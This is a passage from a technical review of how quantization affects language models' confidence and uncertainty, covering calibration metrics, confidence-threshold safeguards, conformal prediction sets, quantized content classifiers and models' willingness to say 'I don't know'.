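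Quantization also changes some answers, which can raise AUROC even as accuracy falls. If answer 5 in the original column changed from right to wrong at the same confidence, accuracy would fall from four in six to three in six. AUROC would rise from 0.75 to 0.89 because the model had ranked that right answer badly.

### One model in four subject areas

In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (April 2026), the independent researcher Jon-Paul Cacioli compared two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same 3,000 trivia questions about arts, history, geography and science. One version used 16 bits and the other used Q5_K_M, a llama.cpp format with a nominal 5 bits. Both ran in the same software on the same graphics card. Cacioli measured confidence as the answer's average log-probability per token.

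Cacioli had not planned this comparison. He trained the model on science questions to improve its confidence in science, its weakest area at Q5_K_M. His software couldn't produce Q5_K_M files of the trained versions, so he tested them at 16 bits. None of his four registered predictions held, and he compared the two formats to find out why.

He had identified the weak area with M-ratio, a measure from signal detection theory. In a typical experiment, a person decides whether a faint signal is present. The evidence from trials with and without a signal forms two overlapping bell curves, and d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. Someone who reports a signal on 69% of the trials that have one and on 31% of those that don't has a d′ of about 1.0.

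Meta-d′ describes the person's confidence in those decisions. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need for its confidence to separate right decisions from wrong ones as well as the person's confidence does. The ratio of the two is

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

A value of 1 means that confidence reflects all the evidence behind the decisions. A value below 1 means that confidence reflects only some of that evidence, and a value above 1 means that it carries more information than expected from the decisions.

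| Area, from 16 bits to Q5_K_M | d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.559 → 0.891 | 0.862 → 0.540 | 1.542 → 0.606 | 0.680 → 0.710 |
| History | 0.722 → 0.675 | 0.339 → 0.415 | 0.470 → 0.615 | 0.672 → 0.669 |
| Geography | 0.648 → 0.410 | 0.518 → 0.497 | 0.798 → 1.210 | 0.668 → 0.629 |
| Science | 0.461 → 0.365 | 0.663 → 0.493 | 1.436 → 1.352 | 0.643 → 0.619 |

Ranked by M-ratio, arts was the best of the four areas at 16 bits and the worst at Q5_K_M. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between the two orderings, although the ranks in his table give −0.20. Ranked by AUROC, the areas had the same order in both formats. He concludes that quantization leaves the ranking signal intact and distorts M-ratio by changing d′ more in some areas than in others.

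The change in d′ explains only about half of the fall in the M-ratio in arts. If meta-d′ had stayed at 0.862, the M-ratio would have fallen from 1.542 to 0.967. The rest of the fall, to 0.606, comes from the drop in meta-d′. Meta-d′ fell by more than a third in arts while AUROC rose, which is odd because both measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Much of this movement could be chance. When Cacioli compared two differently trained 16-bit versions on the science questions, the 95% interval for the difference in meta-d′ ran from −0.46 to 0.42. The change in arts, 0.32, is smaller than that margin of error, although arts had more questions. Dividing by a small d′ to get the M-ratio magnifies such errors. In science at Q5_K_M, raising d′ by 0.1 would lower the M-ratio from 1.35 to 1.06. Changing only the questions also changed the M-ratio. At Q5_K_M, science had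 the lowest M-ratio of the four areas, 0.788, on an earlier set of 5,000 questions, but the highest on this one.

Cacioli has since stopped using the measure for open-ended questions. Meta-d′ requires a decision between two alternatives, and a model that writes a free answer makes no such decision (Cacioli, 2026, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*). The M-ratio results are therefore weak evidence about quantization.

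The AUROC results are more meaningful, but they don't establish that ranking quality is stable. Two unrelated orderings of four areas would match by chance one time in 24. At 16 bits, history and geography were 0.004 apart, while the standard error of each value is roughly 0.02, so their order could easily have been reversed. AUROC also fell by 0.039 in geography and rose by 0.030 in arts. Cacioli gives no intervals for these changes. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of each change would be about 0.03, so the data are consistent with no effect and also with a loss of several hundredths in some areas.

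Scoring errors can change AUROC more than a change of format does. In the July revision of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli reports that his automatic scorer had marked many right answers wrong because they appeared inside longer sentences. Correcting the scorer lowered Mistral-7B's AUROC from 0.855 to 0.792, a larger change than any between the two formats of Llama. A quantized model that writes longer or shorter answers than its original could therefore appear better or worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

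All four models in that paper ran at Q5_K_M, and their confidence clearly helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 58.4% to 82.8% when it answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about. Cacioli assumes that quantization preserves how a model ranks its answers by confidence, and cites as support that accuracy rose steadily with confidence in every model. This shows that the quantized models rank answers well, but not that they rank them as well as the original models did.

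### Coverage in visual question answering

Kurz, Wieczorek and colleagues made a direct comparison at lower precision in *Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Reliable VQA with Multimodal LLMs*. They quantized the weights of two models that answer questions about images, Idefics3-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B, to 8, 4 and 3 bits. They used HQQ, which needs no sample data, and MBQ, which uses 128 image-and-text samples and accounts for how sensitive the model is to errors in each kind of input. They measured confidence as the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

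Almost nothing changed at 8 bits. The table below covers the lower precisions on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs. Coverage at 1% risk is the largest share of questions a model can answer while getting at most 1% of those answers wrong.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Coverage at 1% risk | AURC | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics3, 16-bit | 79.3% | 0.051 | 23.6% | 0.063 | 0.78 |
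| Idefics3, 4-bit HQQ | 77.2% | 0.061 | 16.3% | 0.074 | 0.77 |
| Idefics3, 4-bit MBQ | 78.1% | 0.052 | 18.0% | 0.070 | 0.77 |
| Idefics3, 3-bit HQQ | 64.0% | 0.079 | 0.1% | 0.174 | 0.65 |
| Idefics3, 3-bit MBQ | 71.2% | 0.039 | 7.2% | 0.106 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2-VL, 16-bit | 83.0% | 0.035 | 42.6% | 0.038 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2-VL, 4-bit HQQ | 82.2% | 0.040 | 39.5% | 0.041 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2-VL, 4-bit MBQ | 82.5% | 0.037 | 41.1% | 0.039 | 0.86 |
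| Qwen2-VL, 3-bit HQQ | 80.1% | 0.091 | 21.2% | 0.055 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-VL, 3-bit MBQ | 81.2% | 0.046 | 37.7% | 0.045 | 0.85 |

Kurz and colleagues conclude that quantization degrades both accuracy and reliability. But coverage and AURC get worse whenever a model makes more mistakes, even if it ranks its answers as well as before. The last column, which is not in their paper, adjusts for this. With an error rate of e, a random order gives an AURC of e on average, and a perfect order gives e + (1 − e) × ln(1 − e). The ranking score is the share of the distance between these two values that the model covers, so 0 means a random order and 1 a perfect one:

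Ranking score = (e − AURC) / (−(1 − e) × ln(1 − e))

It is approximate because VQAv2 gives partial credit for some answers.

At 4 bits, the score changed by about 0.01 at most, so nearly all of the increase in AURC came from lost accuracy, not from a worse ranking of answers by confidence. At 3 bits, HQQ damaged the ranking, especially in Idefics3, while MBQ preserved most of it.

The score averages over the whole curve, so it can miss changes among the most confident answers. In Idefics3, 4-bit quantization cut coverage at 1% risk by about a quarter with MBQ and by almost a third with HQQ. If the original model answers 236 of 1,000 questions at that limit, only two of those answers can be wrong, so a few new high-confidence errors are enough to reduce coverage sharply.

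Idefics3 also became better calibrated but less useful under 3-bit MBQ. Its ECE improved from 0.051 to 0.039, but its coverage at 1% risk fell from 23.6% to 7.2%. Someone choosing by ECE alone would pick the quantized version, which can answer less than a third as many questions at that risk.

Kurz and colleagues also trained a separate confidence estimator, Selector. This small network uses the model's internal representations of the image and the question, the state from which the model produces its first token, and the probability of the answer to predict whether the answer is right. With Selector, 4-bit MBQ reached a coverage at 1% risk of 32.9% in Idefics3 and 45.4% in Qwen2-VL, both higher than the 16-bit models reached without it.

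Selector also improved the 16-bit models, to 36.3% and 46.4%, so much of that gain is unrelated to quantization. For Idefics3, Selector narrowed the gap between the 16-bit model and 4-bit MBQ from 5.6 points to 3.4, but the gap with 3-bit MBQ stayed above 16 points. Coverage fell further on questions written to be difficult and on photographs taken by blind people, and Selector delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

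### Error detection in quantized text models

Few studies measure ranking quality in the same text model before and after quantization. The main evidence comes from Ayadi and colleagues, whose 4-bit models often matched or exceeded the AUROC of the originals, though they report no confidence intervals. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) tests hallucination detectors at 16, 8 and 4 bits, but is mainly about a new detector. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), errors stayed under a 10% limit at all three precisions, but quantization had more effect on the share of questions answered.

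Khan and T (2026) held the answers fixed in *One Model, Two Precisions*. They simulated round-to-nearest quantization on Qwen3-0.6B and used 8,398 multiple-choice questions. An 8-bit copy chose the answers, and copies with fewer bits then assigned a probability to each chosen answer. Any difference in AUROC between the copies therefore comes from their probabilities, not from different mistakes.

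| Copy | Its own accuracy | AUROC of its probability for the 8-bit copy's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6-bit | 49.8% | 0.688 |
| 4-bit, one scale per 32 weights | 39.6% | 0.587 |
| 4-bit, one scale per 128 weights | 36.8% | 0.550 |
| 3-bit | 24.6% | 0.472 |

The 6-bit copy separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the 8-bit copy's entropy did (0.686). The 4-bit copy lost most of this separation, and the 3-bit copy did no better than guessing. Accuracy collapsed too, so checking accuracy alone would have shown that something was wrong. Plain rounding is a severe test for such a small model, and methods such as GPTQ and AWQ usually lose less accuracy at the same number of bits.

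Khan and T compared 4-bit rounding with adding random noise to the weights, matched in size to the rounding errors. Three draws of this noise gave AUROC values from 0.531 to 0.649, a range that includes the 0.550 from rounding. This fits the idea that quantization harms ranking as random noise does, and that the amount of damage matters more than its source.

They also tested whether disagreement between two precisions could reveal errors. For Qwen3-0.6B, the best disagreement-based score reached an AUROC of 0.684, against 0.682 for the 8-bit copy's entropy, which requires no extra computation. Rerunning the 8-bit copy with the options in a different order worked better, with an AUROC of 0.732.

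Other studies test detectors only on models that are already at 4 bits, so they can't show what quantization changed. In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) tested four detectors on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B with 200 trivia questions each. AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.89, and the best detector for one model was not the best for the other. But Llama got only 12 questions right and Qwen only 5, so the intervals around the AUROC values are very wide. Llama's 6% accuracy is also far below the 54.9% that Ayadi and colleagues recorded for the 16-bit version on the same dataset. Rounding to 4 bits is unlikely to explain the gap, and the prompt or the scoring may have been at fault.

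In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of three 4-bit models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00, so a great deal of information about truth can survive 4-bit rounding. However, the answers came from the datasets rather than the models, and detecting a model's own mistakes could be much harder. In one dataset, another language model had written the false answers, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise their style.

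When models state their confidence as a number, that number may do little to separate right answers from wrong ones even before quantization. *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (2025) covers 48 models, six of them quantized, on medical questions. OpenAI's o1-mini, a commercial model, had the highest AUROC, at 0.626.

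## Safeguards that act on a confidence threshold

Many safeguards compare a model's confidence with a threshold and act on the result. If developers choose the threshold using the full-precision model and keep it after quantization, the safeguard can let more errors through or hold back more correct answers, even when accuracy stays the same. This risk follows from the confidence shifts researchers have measured, but direct tests of it are hard to find. Developers can reduce the risk by choosing the threshold again using the quantized model.

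### What the threshold decides

In selective answering, software shows an answer only if the model's confidence reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, and otherwise abstains. Developers usually choose the threshold using questions with known answers, for example by taking the lowest value that keeps the error rate among the answers shown at or below 5%.

A model cascade sends the questions that a small model is unsure about to a larger model. In the usual form, described in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), the models run in order, and the first one whose highest option probability reaches its threshold gives the answer. A person can also replace the larger model. The small model is often compressed. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) describes a compressed model on a local device that sends uncertain cases to a model in the cloud, and notes that this rule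 has no formal guarantee. According to *Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment* (2025), developers typically set the threshold equal to the reliability they want, so with a 90% target, the small model hands over every question on which its confidence is below 0.9. This choice treats the small model's confidence as its actual chance of being correct, so it depends directly on calibration.

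A content classifier estimates the probability that a message breaks a rule, and the system blocks the message if that probability is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful messages but blocks more harmless ones. Some systems add a second threshold. In *CorrectGuard* (2026), a separate model estimates whether the classifier's decision is right, so that the system can pass doubtful decisions on. With one such model, a system that allowed errors in 10% of the decisions it accepted could accept only about 36% of the classifier Qwen3Guard's decisions.

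A prediction set is a list of candidate answers, and a longer list signals more uncertainty. Software can act when the list has one candidate and ask for help when it has several. *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) instead asks the model the question again with only the listed options. If the list omits the right answer, the second attempt can't recover it.

### When developers keep the old threshold

In an invented example, a full-precision model answers 1,000 questions, and 700 of its answers clear the confidence threshold. Quantization then changes the model's confidence in some answers without changing any of the answers.

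| | Answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-precision model | 700 | 35 | 5.0% |
| Answers that drop below the threshold | −60 | −6 | |
| Answers that rise above it | +40 | +16 | |
| Quantized model | 680 | 45 | 6.6% |

The model's accuracy over all 1,000 questions is unchanged, but the error rate among the answers shown rises. The 40 new answers come from the group the original model was less sure of, where mistakes are more common.

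In a cascade, both errors and costs would rise. Take an example from *Gatekeeper* (2025), in which the small model needs 20% of the larger model's computing power, and assume that the larger model gets 90% of the questions passed to it right. Before quantization, it receives 300 questions and gets 30 wrong, so the cascade makes 65 errors at 50% of the cost of using the larger model for everything. Afterwards it receives 320 questions and gets 32 wrong, for 77 errors at 52% of the cost. (This ignores any savings from quantizing the small model.)

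A developer could easily miss the change. The accuracy test does not detect it, and even a test of the threshold on the same 1,000 questions gives a borderline result. If wrong answers were equally likely to cross the threshold in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 6 would occur about 5% of the time.

The effect of keeping the old threshold depends on how quantization changes the margins. If it shrinks every margin on two-option questions by a factor of 0.8, only answers with an original confidence of at least 0.94 still reach a threshold of 0.90. The model shows fewer answers, with fewer errors among them. Lowering the threshold to 0.85 restores the original selection. If quantization adds noise to the margins, it reorders the answers, so a new threshold can restore either the number of answers or the error rate but usually not both.

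A very high threshold has the same problem. Probabilities near 0.99 change little, but a margin change of 0.4 still raises an answer from 0.986 to just above 0.99. At any threshold, the number of answers that cross depends on how many have margins close to the threshold's.

### The nearest tests

Most studies of selective answering don't test a fixed threshold. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), for instance, reports the error rate when a model answers 80% or 90% of the questions, which lets the threshold differ from model to model. Kurz and colleagues also chose the threshold separately for each quantized version when they measured how many questions it could answer at 1% risk.

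Khan and T likewise took their confidence scores from the quantized copy that gave the answers. As in Dutta and colleagues' tests, the 16-bit original of Qwen3-0.6B and its 8-bit and 6-bit copies were almost equally accurate but gave some different answers. The 8-bit copy answered 5.0% of questions differently from the original, and the 6-bit copy answered 15.8% differently from the 8-bit copy.

The closest test of carrying a cut-off over from an original model to its quantized version is in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026). They used SQuAD2, a set of questions about passages that don't always contain the answer. Eight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters labelled each question "answerable" or "unanswerable", which amounts to a cut-off of 0.5 on the probability of "answerable". They applied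 the same rule to each original model and its 4-bit versions.

| Quantization sample for GPTQ | Same decision as the original | Average change in the share judged answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 74.5% | 22.7 points |
| Question-answering examples chosen at random | 82.7% | 13.5 points |
| Three quarters uncertain examples, one quarter general | 85.0% | 10.0 points |

With Wikipedia text as the quantization sample, a quarter of the decisions changed. Most of the changes within a model must have gone the same way, because an even split would have left the share judged answerable almost the same. For a single model with these average values, about 24.1% of decisions would have changed in one direction and 1.4% in the other. This looks more like a systematic shift than the symmetric noise that Felicio found in running text. A new cut-off could correct much of such a shift, but Yang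 and colleagues didn't test one.

Even with the best sample in the table, 15% of decisions changed. Yang and colleagues warn that shifts like these can cause a system to answer when it should defer, or to hold back useful answers. However, the 0.5 cut-off is the point where the two options are equally likely. It was not tuned on the original models to reach a chosen error rate, so the result doesn't show how a tuned threshold would perform.

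*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) tested a change other than quantization, but its results suggest what might happen to a confidence threshold. A threshold chosen with 18 frames per video kept the error rate almost unchanged when the model saw only 6 frames (9.4% and 9.3%), but the share of questions answered fell from 63.7% to 53.7%.

*Seeing the Options* (2026) compares checkpoints (saved versions) of a model that should abstain when none of its options is right. With one fixed threshold, how often the model abstained in these cases differed by 16.5 percentage points between checkpoints. Giving each checkpoint its own threshold cut the spread to 5.4 points, so most of the difference came from the threshold rather than from how well each checkpoint recognised these cases.

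The same work also describes a way to set the threshold without labelled answers. The developer runs the model on ordinary requests and sets the threshold so that the model abstains on a fixed share of them, which gave a spread of 4.9 points. In the invented example above, the developer would adjust the threshold until the quantized model again showed 700 answers. This wouldn't guarantee a 5% error rate, because finding the errors requires labelled questions. The fixed abstention rate will also be too high or too low if the share of hard requests changes much.

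### Quantized content classifiers

Meta's Llama Guard models label messages "safe" or "unsafe". *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes a phone version with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. It takes up 0.4 GB, compared with 2.8 GB for Llama Guard 3-1B. The table shows the false positive rate, the share of harmless messages that the classifier labels unsafe.

| Language | Llama Guard 3-1B | 4-bit version |
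|---|---|---|
| English | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| French | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| German | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| Spanish | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Vietnamese | 9.9% | 13.0% |
| Indonesian | 8.3% | 12.1% |

On 10,000 harmless French messages, false alarms would rise from 120 to 720. Fedorov and colleagues say in their introduction that the 4-bit version has better false positive rates in English and five of the eight other languages. Their results show an improvement only in English, no change in Italian and Spanish, and higher rates in the other six, which developers who test only in English would miss. The introduction's claim holds better for F1, a score that combines missed harmful messages with false alarms.

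These results don't isolate the effect of rounding, because Fedorov and colleagues also removed a quarter of the model's layers, narrowed the rest and trained the smaller model to imitate an 8-billion-parameter classifier. They didn't start from the finished Llama Guard 3-1B, and they didn't vary the cut-off. A separate cut-off for French might bring false alarms back down, but it would let more harmful messages through, and the published figures don't show how many.

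*Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3-8B detected 33% of threats and its 8-bit version 28%. The reported times imply only 100 tests, so chance could explain the gap. The supposedly full-precision model may also have been quantized, since it used 4.89 GB of memory, while Fedorov and colleagues list its size as 14.9 GB at 16 bits.

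Quantization barely changes some safety scores. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) uses a model's internal activations to check whether someone has removed its safety training. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the score changed by at most 4.4% at 8 or 4 bits. At 4 bits, the model's score for harmful content was 5.42, while the cut-offs that worked on the tested models lay between 3.5 and 4.5, so a change of that size couldn't alter the verdict. But this score describes a whole model, whereas a content classifier scores each message, and some messages will always be close enough to its cut-off that a small shift could change the result.

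### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction is a popular way to build prediction sets. *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023) applies it to language models. If α is the share of sets that may miss the right answer, such as 0.10, the method has four steps:

1. Run the model on n held-out questions with known answers.
2. Give each question a score that is higher when the model fits the right answer worse.
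3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new question, score every option as if it were the right answer and keep those at or below the threshold.

The simplest score, called LAC (for "least ambiguous set-valued classifier"), is 1 minus the probability of the right answer. Suppose nine held-out questions have right-answer probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10, and the target is 80%. The cutoff is the eighth-lowest score, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. That score is 0.70, so the set for a new question includes every option with a probability of at least 0.30. For the chlorine question, with bromine at 0.47, argon at 0.29, sulfur at 0.17 and fluorine at 0.06, the set contains only bromine and misses the right answer, argon.

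The APS score (for "adaptive prediction sets") is the probability of the right answer plus the probabilities of all options ranked above it. In the same example, bromine scores 0.47, argon 0.76, sulfur 0.94 and fluorine 1.00. With a threshold of 0.80, the set would contain bromine and argon. APS sets adapt better to the difficulty of a question but are usually larger.

The guarantee relies on exchangeability, meaning that the held-out and new questions could swap places without changing the probabilities. The new question's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it has at least a 1 − α chance of falling at or below the threshold, however poor the model is. A bad model needs larger sets to reach 90% coverage.

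Developers can restore the guarantee by running the quantized model on the held-out questions and setting a new threshold, because all the scores then come from the same model. Any damage from quantization makes the prediction sets larger.

If they keep the threshold from the original model, the scores come from two different models and the guarantee no longer applies. Coverage could rise or fall. In the chlorine example, the shift described earlier lowers bromine's probability to 0.40 and raises argon's to 0.36. With the old limit of 0.30, argon, the right answer, would join the set. On another question, the right answer could drop out of the set.

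A simple calculation suggests which shifts matter most. Suppose each question has two options, the right answer's margin follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and the old threshold gave 90% coverage.

| Effect of quantization on the right answer's margin | Coverage with the old threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 90.0% |
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 | 89.3% |
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 | 87.4% |
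| Every margin falls by 0.5 | 84.9% |

Noise lowers coverage slightly because more right answers start just inside the limit than just outside it. A shift in one direction does much more damage than noise of similar size. The SQuAD2 results suggest that such shifts can happen, so errors may not cancel out.

### Average coverage and uncertain questions

Even a refitted threshold guarantees coverage only on average. Suppose 750 of 1,000 questions are easy for a model and 250 are hard.

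| | Easy questions covered | Hard questions covered | All questions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-precision model | 720 (96%) | 180 (72%) | 900 (90%) |
| Quantized model, new threshold | 735 (98%) | 165 (66%) | 900 (90%) |

Average coverage is the same in both rows, but coverage of the hard questions has fallen. This matters because quantization changes probabilities most on uncertain answers, the ones a safeguard is supposed to catch. Developers could check for this by measuring coverage separately for questions on which the original model was confident and those on which it was unsure.

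### A threshold for agreement with the original

Developers can also use conformal prediction to identify when the quantized model's top choice is likely to match the original's. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) does this for retrieval systems, which rank candidates such as documents. Developers run both models on unlabelled inputs. For each input, they measure how much quantization changed the score gap between the quantized model's first choice and each other candidate, and record the largest change. They then choose a threshold that at most 5%, for example, of the recorded changes exceed.

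At deployment, the system accepts the quantized model's first choice only if its lead over the second reaches the threshold. The first choice can differ from the original model's only when the lead is smaller than the recorded movement, so the system should accept a changed choice on at most 5% of all inputs. If it accepts the first choice on only half of the inputs, up to 10% of the accepted choices could have changed. The guarantee also covers only agreement with the original model, which may be wrong.

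The method needs no labels and runs the full-precision model only to set the threshold. Quantization methods such as GPTQ already run that model on sample text, so this adds little computation.

### The June 2026 benchmark

*Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* is the largest test of prediction sets in compressed language models. It covers 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Qwen3, DeepSeek and Falcon families. The five tasks are exam questions, reading comprehension, everyday inference, choosing a reply in a dialogue and choosing a summary. Each task has 2,000 six-option questions, half for setting the threshold and half for testing. The target coverage is 90%. Every version of a model gets its own threshold, so the benchmark measures how much quantization enlarges the sets, but not what happens when developers keep the threshold they set before quantization.

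The protocol comes from *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), which found that higher accuracy was generally accompanied by smaller sets. Sets should therefore grow whenever quantization lowers accuracy, even if quantization has no other effect on uncertainty. The three full-precision Llama-2 models give a rough rate for this growth. From the 70-billion-parameter model to the 7-billion one, accuracy falls by 25.4 points and the average set grows by 0.92 options, or 0.036 options per point. The last column below, which isn't in the benchmark, multiplies this rate by the accuracy each quantized model lost.

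| Llama-2 version | Accuracy | Average set size | Growth | Growth expected from lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GPTQ, W4A16 | 47.09% → 46.20% | 3.09 → 3.11 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 13B, AWQ, W4A16 | 60.72% → 59.73% | 2.60 → 2.80 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 13B, GPTQ, W4A16 | 60.72% → 58.79% | 2.60 → 2.69 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 70B, AWQ, W4A16 | 72.48% → 73.20% | 2.17 → 2.18 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7B, QuaRot, W4A4 | 47.09% → 22.04% | 3.09 → 5.65 | 2.56 | 0.91 |
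| 13B, QuaRot, W4A4 | 60.72% → 45.90% | 2.60 → 3.32 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| 70B, QuaRot, W4A4 | 72.48% → 66.49% | 2.17 → 2.54 | 0.37 | 0.22 |

In W4A16, set sizes mostly stayed close to the original model's. For Llama-3.1-8B under GPTQ, the average set shrank from 2.45 to 2.35 options while accuracy barely changed. The benchmark gives no confidence intervals, and 1,000 questions leave the coverage of each threshold uncertain by about one percentage point, so very small differences in set size mean little.

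Among the W4A16 results in the table, the 13-billion-parameter model under AWQ is the clearest case where uncertainty grew more than accuracy would predict. On the everyday-inference task, its accuracy rose from 59.63% to 61.17%, but its prediction sets grew from 2.83 to 3.13 options. Coverage fell slightly, so higher coverage does not explain the larger sets. On the dialogue task, its sets grew by 0.46 options while accuracy fell by four points, so part of that growth reflects extra mistakes.

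Quantizing Llama-2-7B's weights and activations to 8 bits with QuaRot similarly left average accuracy at about 47% but increased average set size from 3.09 to 3.33 options. Much of the increase came from the dialogue task, where average set size rose from 3.30 to 3.82. SmoothQuant, another 8-bit method, left set size on that task almost unchanged, so the cause may be QuaRot rather than 8-bit precision in general.

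### When the sets contain almost everything

At W4A4, Llama-2-7B under QuaRot needed sets averaging 5.65 of the six options. Random sets averaging 5.4 options could reach 90% coverage. The quantized model's accuracy had also collapsed, so an ordinary accuracy test would have ruled it out.

Some of the growth may reflect the format of the questions. The two added options, "I don't know" and "None of the above", are presumably never right. A model that guesses only among the other four needs an average of just 3.6 options for 90% coverage. Full-precision Falcon-7B is close to this, with 24% accuracy and an average set of 3.75 options. Llama-2-7B under FlatQuant, another W4A4 method, scored 29% with sets of the same size. QuaRot's much larger sets suggest that the model could no longer rule out the two added options.

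In a few cases the sets missed their coverage target, so their size is meaningless. Full-precision Qwen3-32B covered only 65% of the exam questions. The GPTQ version of Qwen3-30B-A3B covered 12.7% of the summary questions. That is exactly half its accuracy on the task, which suggests a fault in the calculation.

In the benchmark, compression harmed larger models less. Under QuaRot, sets grew by 2.56 options in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 but by 0.37 in the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model also lost much less accuracy, which accounts for part of the difference.

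The benchmark also describes the growth in uncertainty as "threshold-like", with set sizes staying stable up to a point and then jumping. The evidence for this comes mainly from pruning, which removes weights instead of rounding them. The evidence for quantization comes from a single model, Llama-2-7B, at four levels of precision. With QuaRot throughout, the average set had 3.09 options at 16 bits, 3.33 at 8 bits, 3.35 at 6 bits and 5.65 at 4 bits. Accuracy also changed little at first and then fell sharply, from 47% at 16 and 8 bits to 45% at 6 bits and 22% at 4 bits. This model may well have a tipping point between 6 and 4 bits when its activations are quantized too, but it affects accuracy as well as uncertainty. The results don't show a similar jump for W4A16, the more common setting.

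## Whether quantized models still say "I don't know"

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, quantized three open chat models to 3 bits and found that they chose "unknown" less often on questions where it was the right answer. The models changed much less at 4 bits and very little at 8. It isn't clear whether they became less able to withhold judgment or made more mistakes of every kind. Researchers have hardly tested whether quantized models still say "I don't know" in free-text answers.

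### Withholding, abstaining and refusing

A model can abstain without a confidence threshold by writing "I don't know" or choosing an answer option with that meaning. This is called expressed abstention. It differs from a safety refusal, in which the model declines to help with a harmful request even though it may know the answer.

Developers can choose a new threshold for abstaining after quantization, but changing how often the model writes "I don't know" usually requires changing the prompt or retraining the model.

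Refusals are weak evidence about whether a model still says "I don't know". *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) compares refusals in small chat models before and after quantization. At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B complied less often both with prompts designed to get around its safety training and with harmless prompts in the same style. Qwen2.5-3B became easier to lead into complying, and Qwen3-4B showed no significant change. None of the 8-bit versions changed significantly.

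*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes questions that have an answer the model may not know from questions that nobody could answer with the information given. Most of the evidence on quantization is about the second kind.

### Why calibrated options are not enough

Quantization can change how likely a model is to abstain without changing the ratios between the probabilities of the real answers. For example, the chlorine question, with its invented logits, could include "I don't know" as a fifth option with a logit of 2.2, and quantization could lower only that logit, by 0.3.

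| Option | Original probability | After quantization |
|---|---|---|
| Sulfur | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Argon | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Fluorine | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Bromine | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| "I don't know" | 0.37 | 0.30 |

The model used to abstain and now incorrectly answers bromine. But bromine's share of the total probability assigned to the four elements is still 0.47, so a calibration test covering only those elements would detect no change.

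Even without quantization, models' abstentions only loosely follow their uncertainty. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct abstained on only about 1% to 9% of medical questions when given the option, although it got only 42% to 56% of them right and its prediction sets averaged 3.6 to 4.8 options. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes the opposite error, in which models chose "Unknown" on some two-option questions but answered those questions with about 66% accuracy when they no longer had that option.

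The prompt can greatly affect how often a model says "I don't know". When Zong and colleagues told models to say it if uncertain, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite still answered 70% of factual questions, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered only 0.2%. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), models that reason in writing often show signs of recognising that a question has no answer and then give one anyway. Quantization could therefore change how often a model says "I don't know" by making it follow instructions less reliably, even if its confidence in the real answers stayed the same.

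### "Unknown" answers from 16 bits to 3

Rath and Maliakkal tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3.5-mini. They quantized only the weights, with one scale for every 64 weights, and compared the models at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits per weight. The models answered 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions about age, gender, race, religion and social class. A passage might mention an older and a younger person and ask which one is forgetful, without giving any evidence. The right answer is always "unknown". Each model answered every question five times at each precision, with different random seeds.

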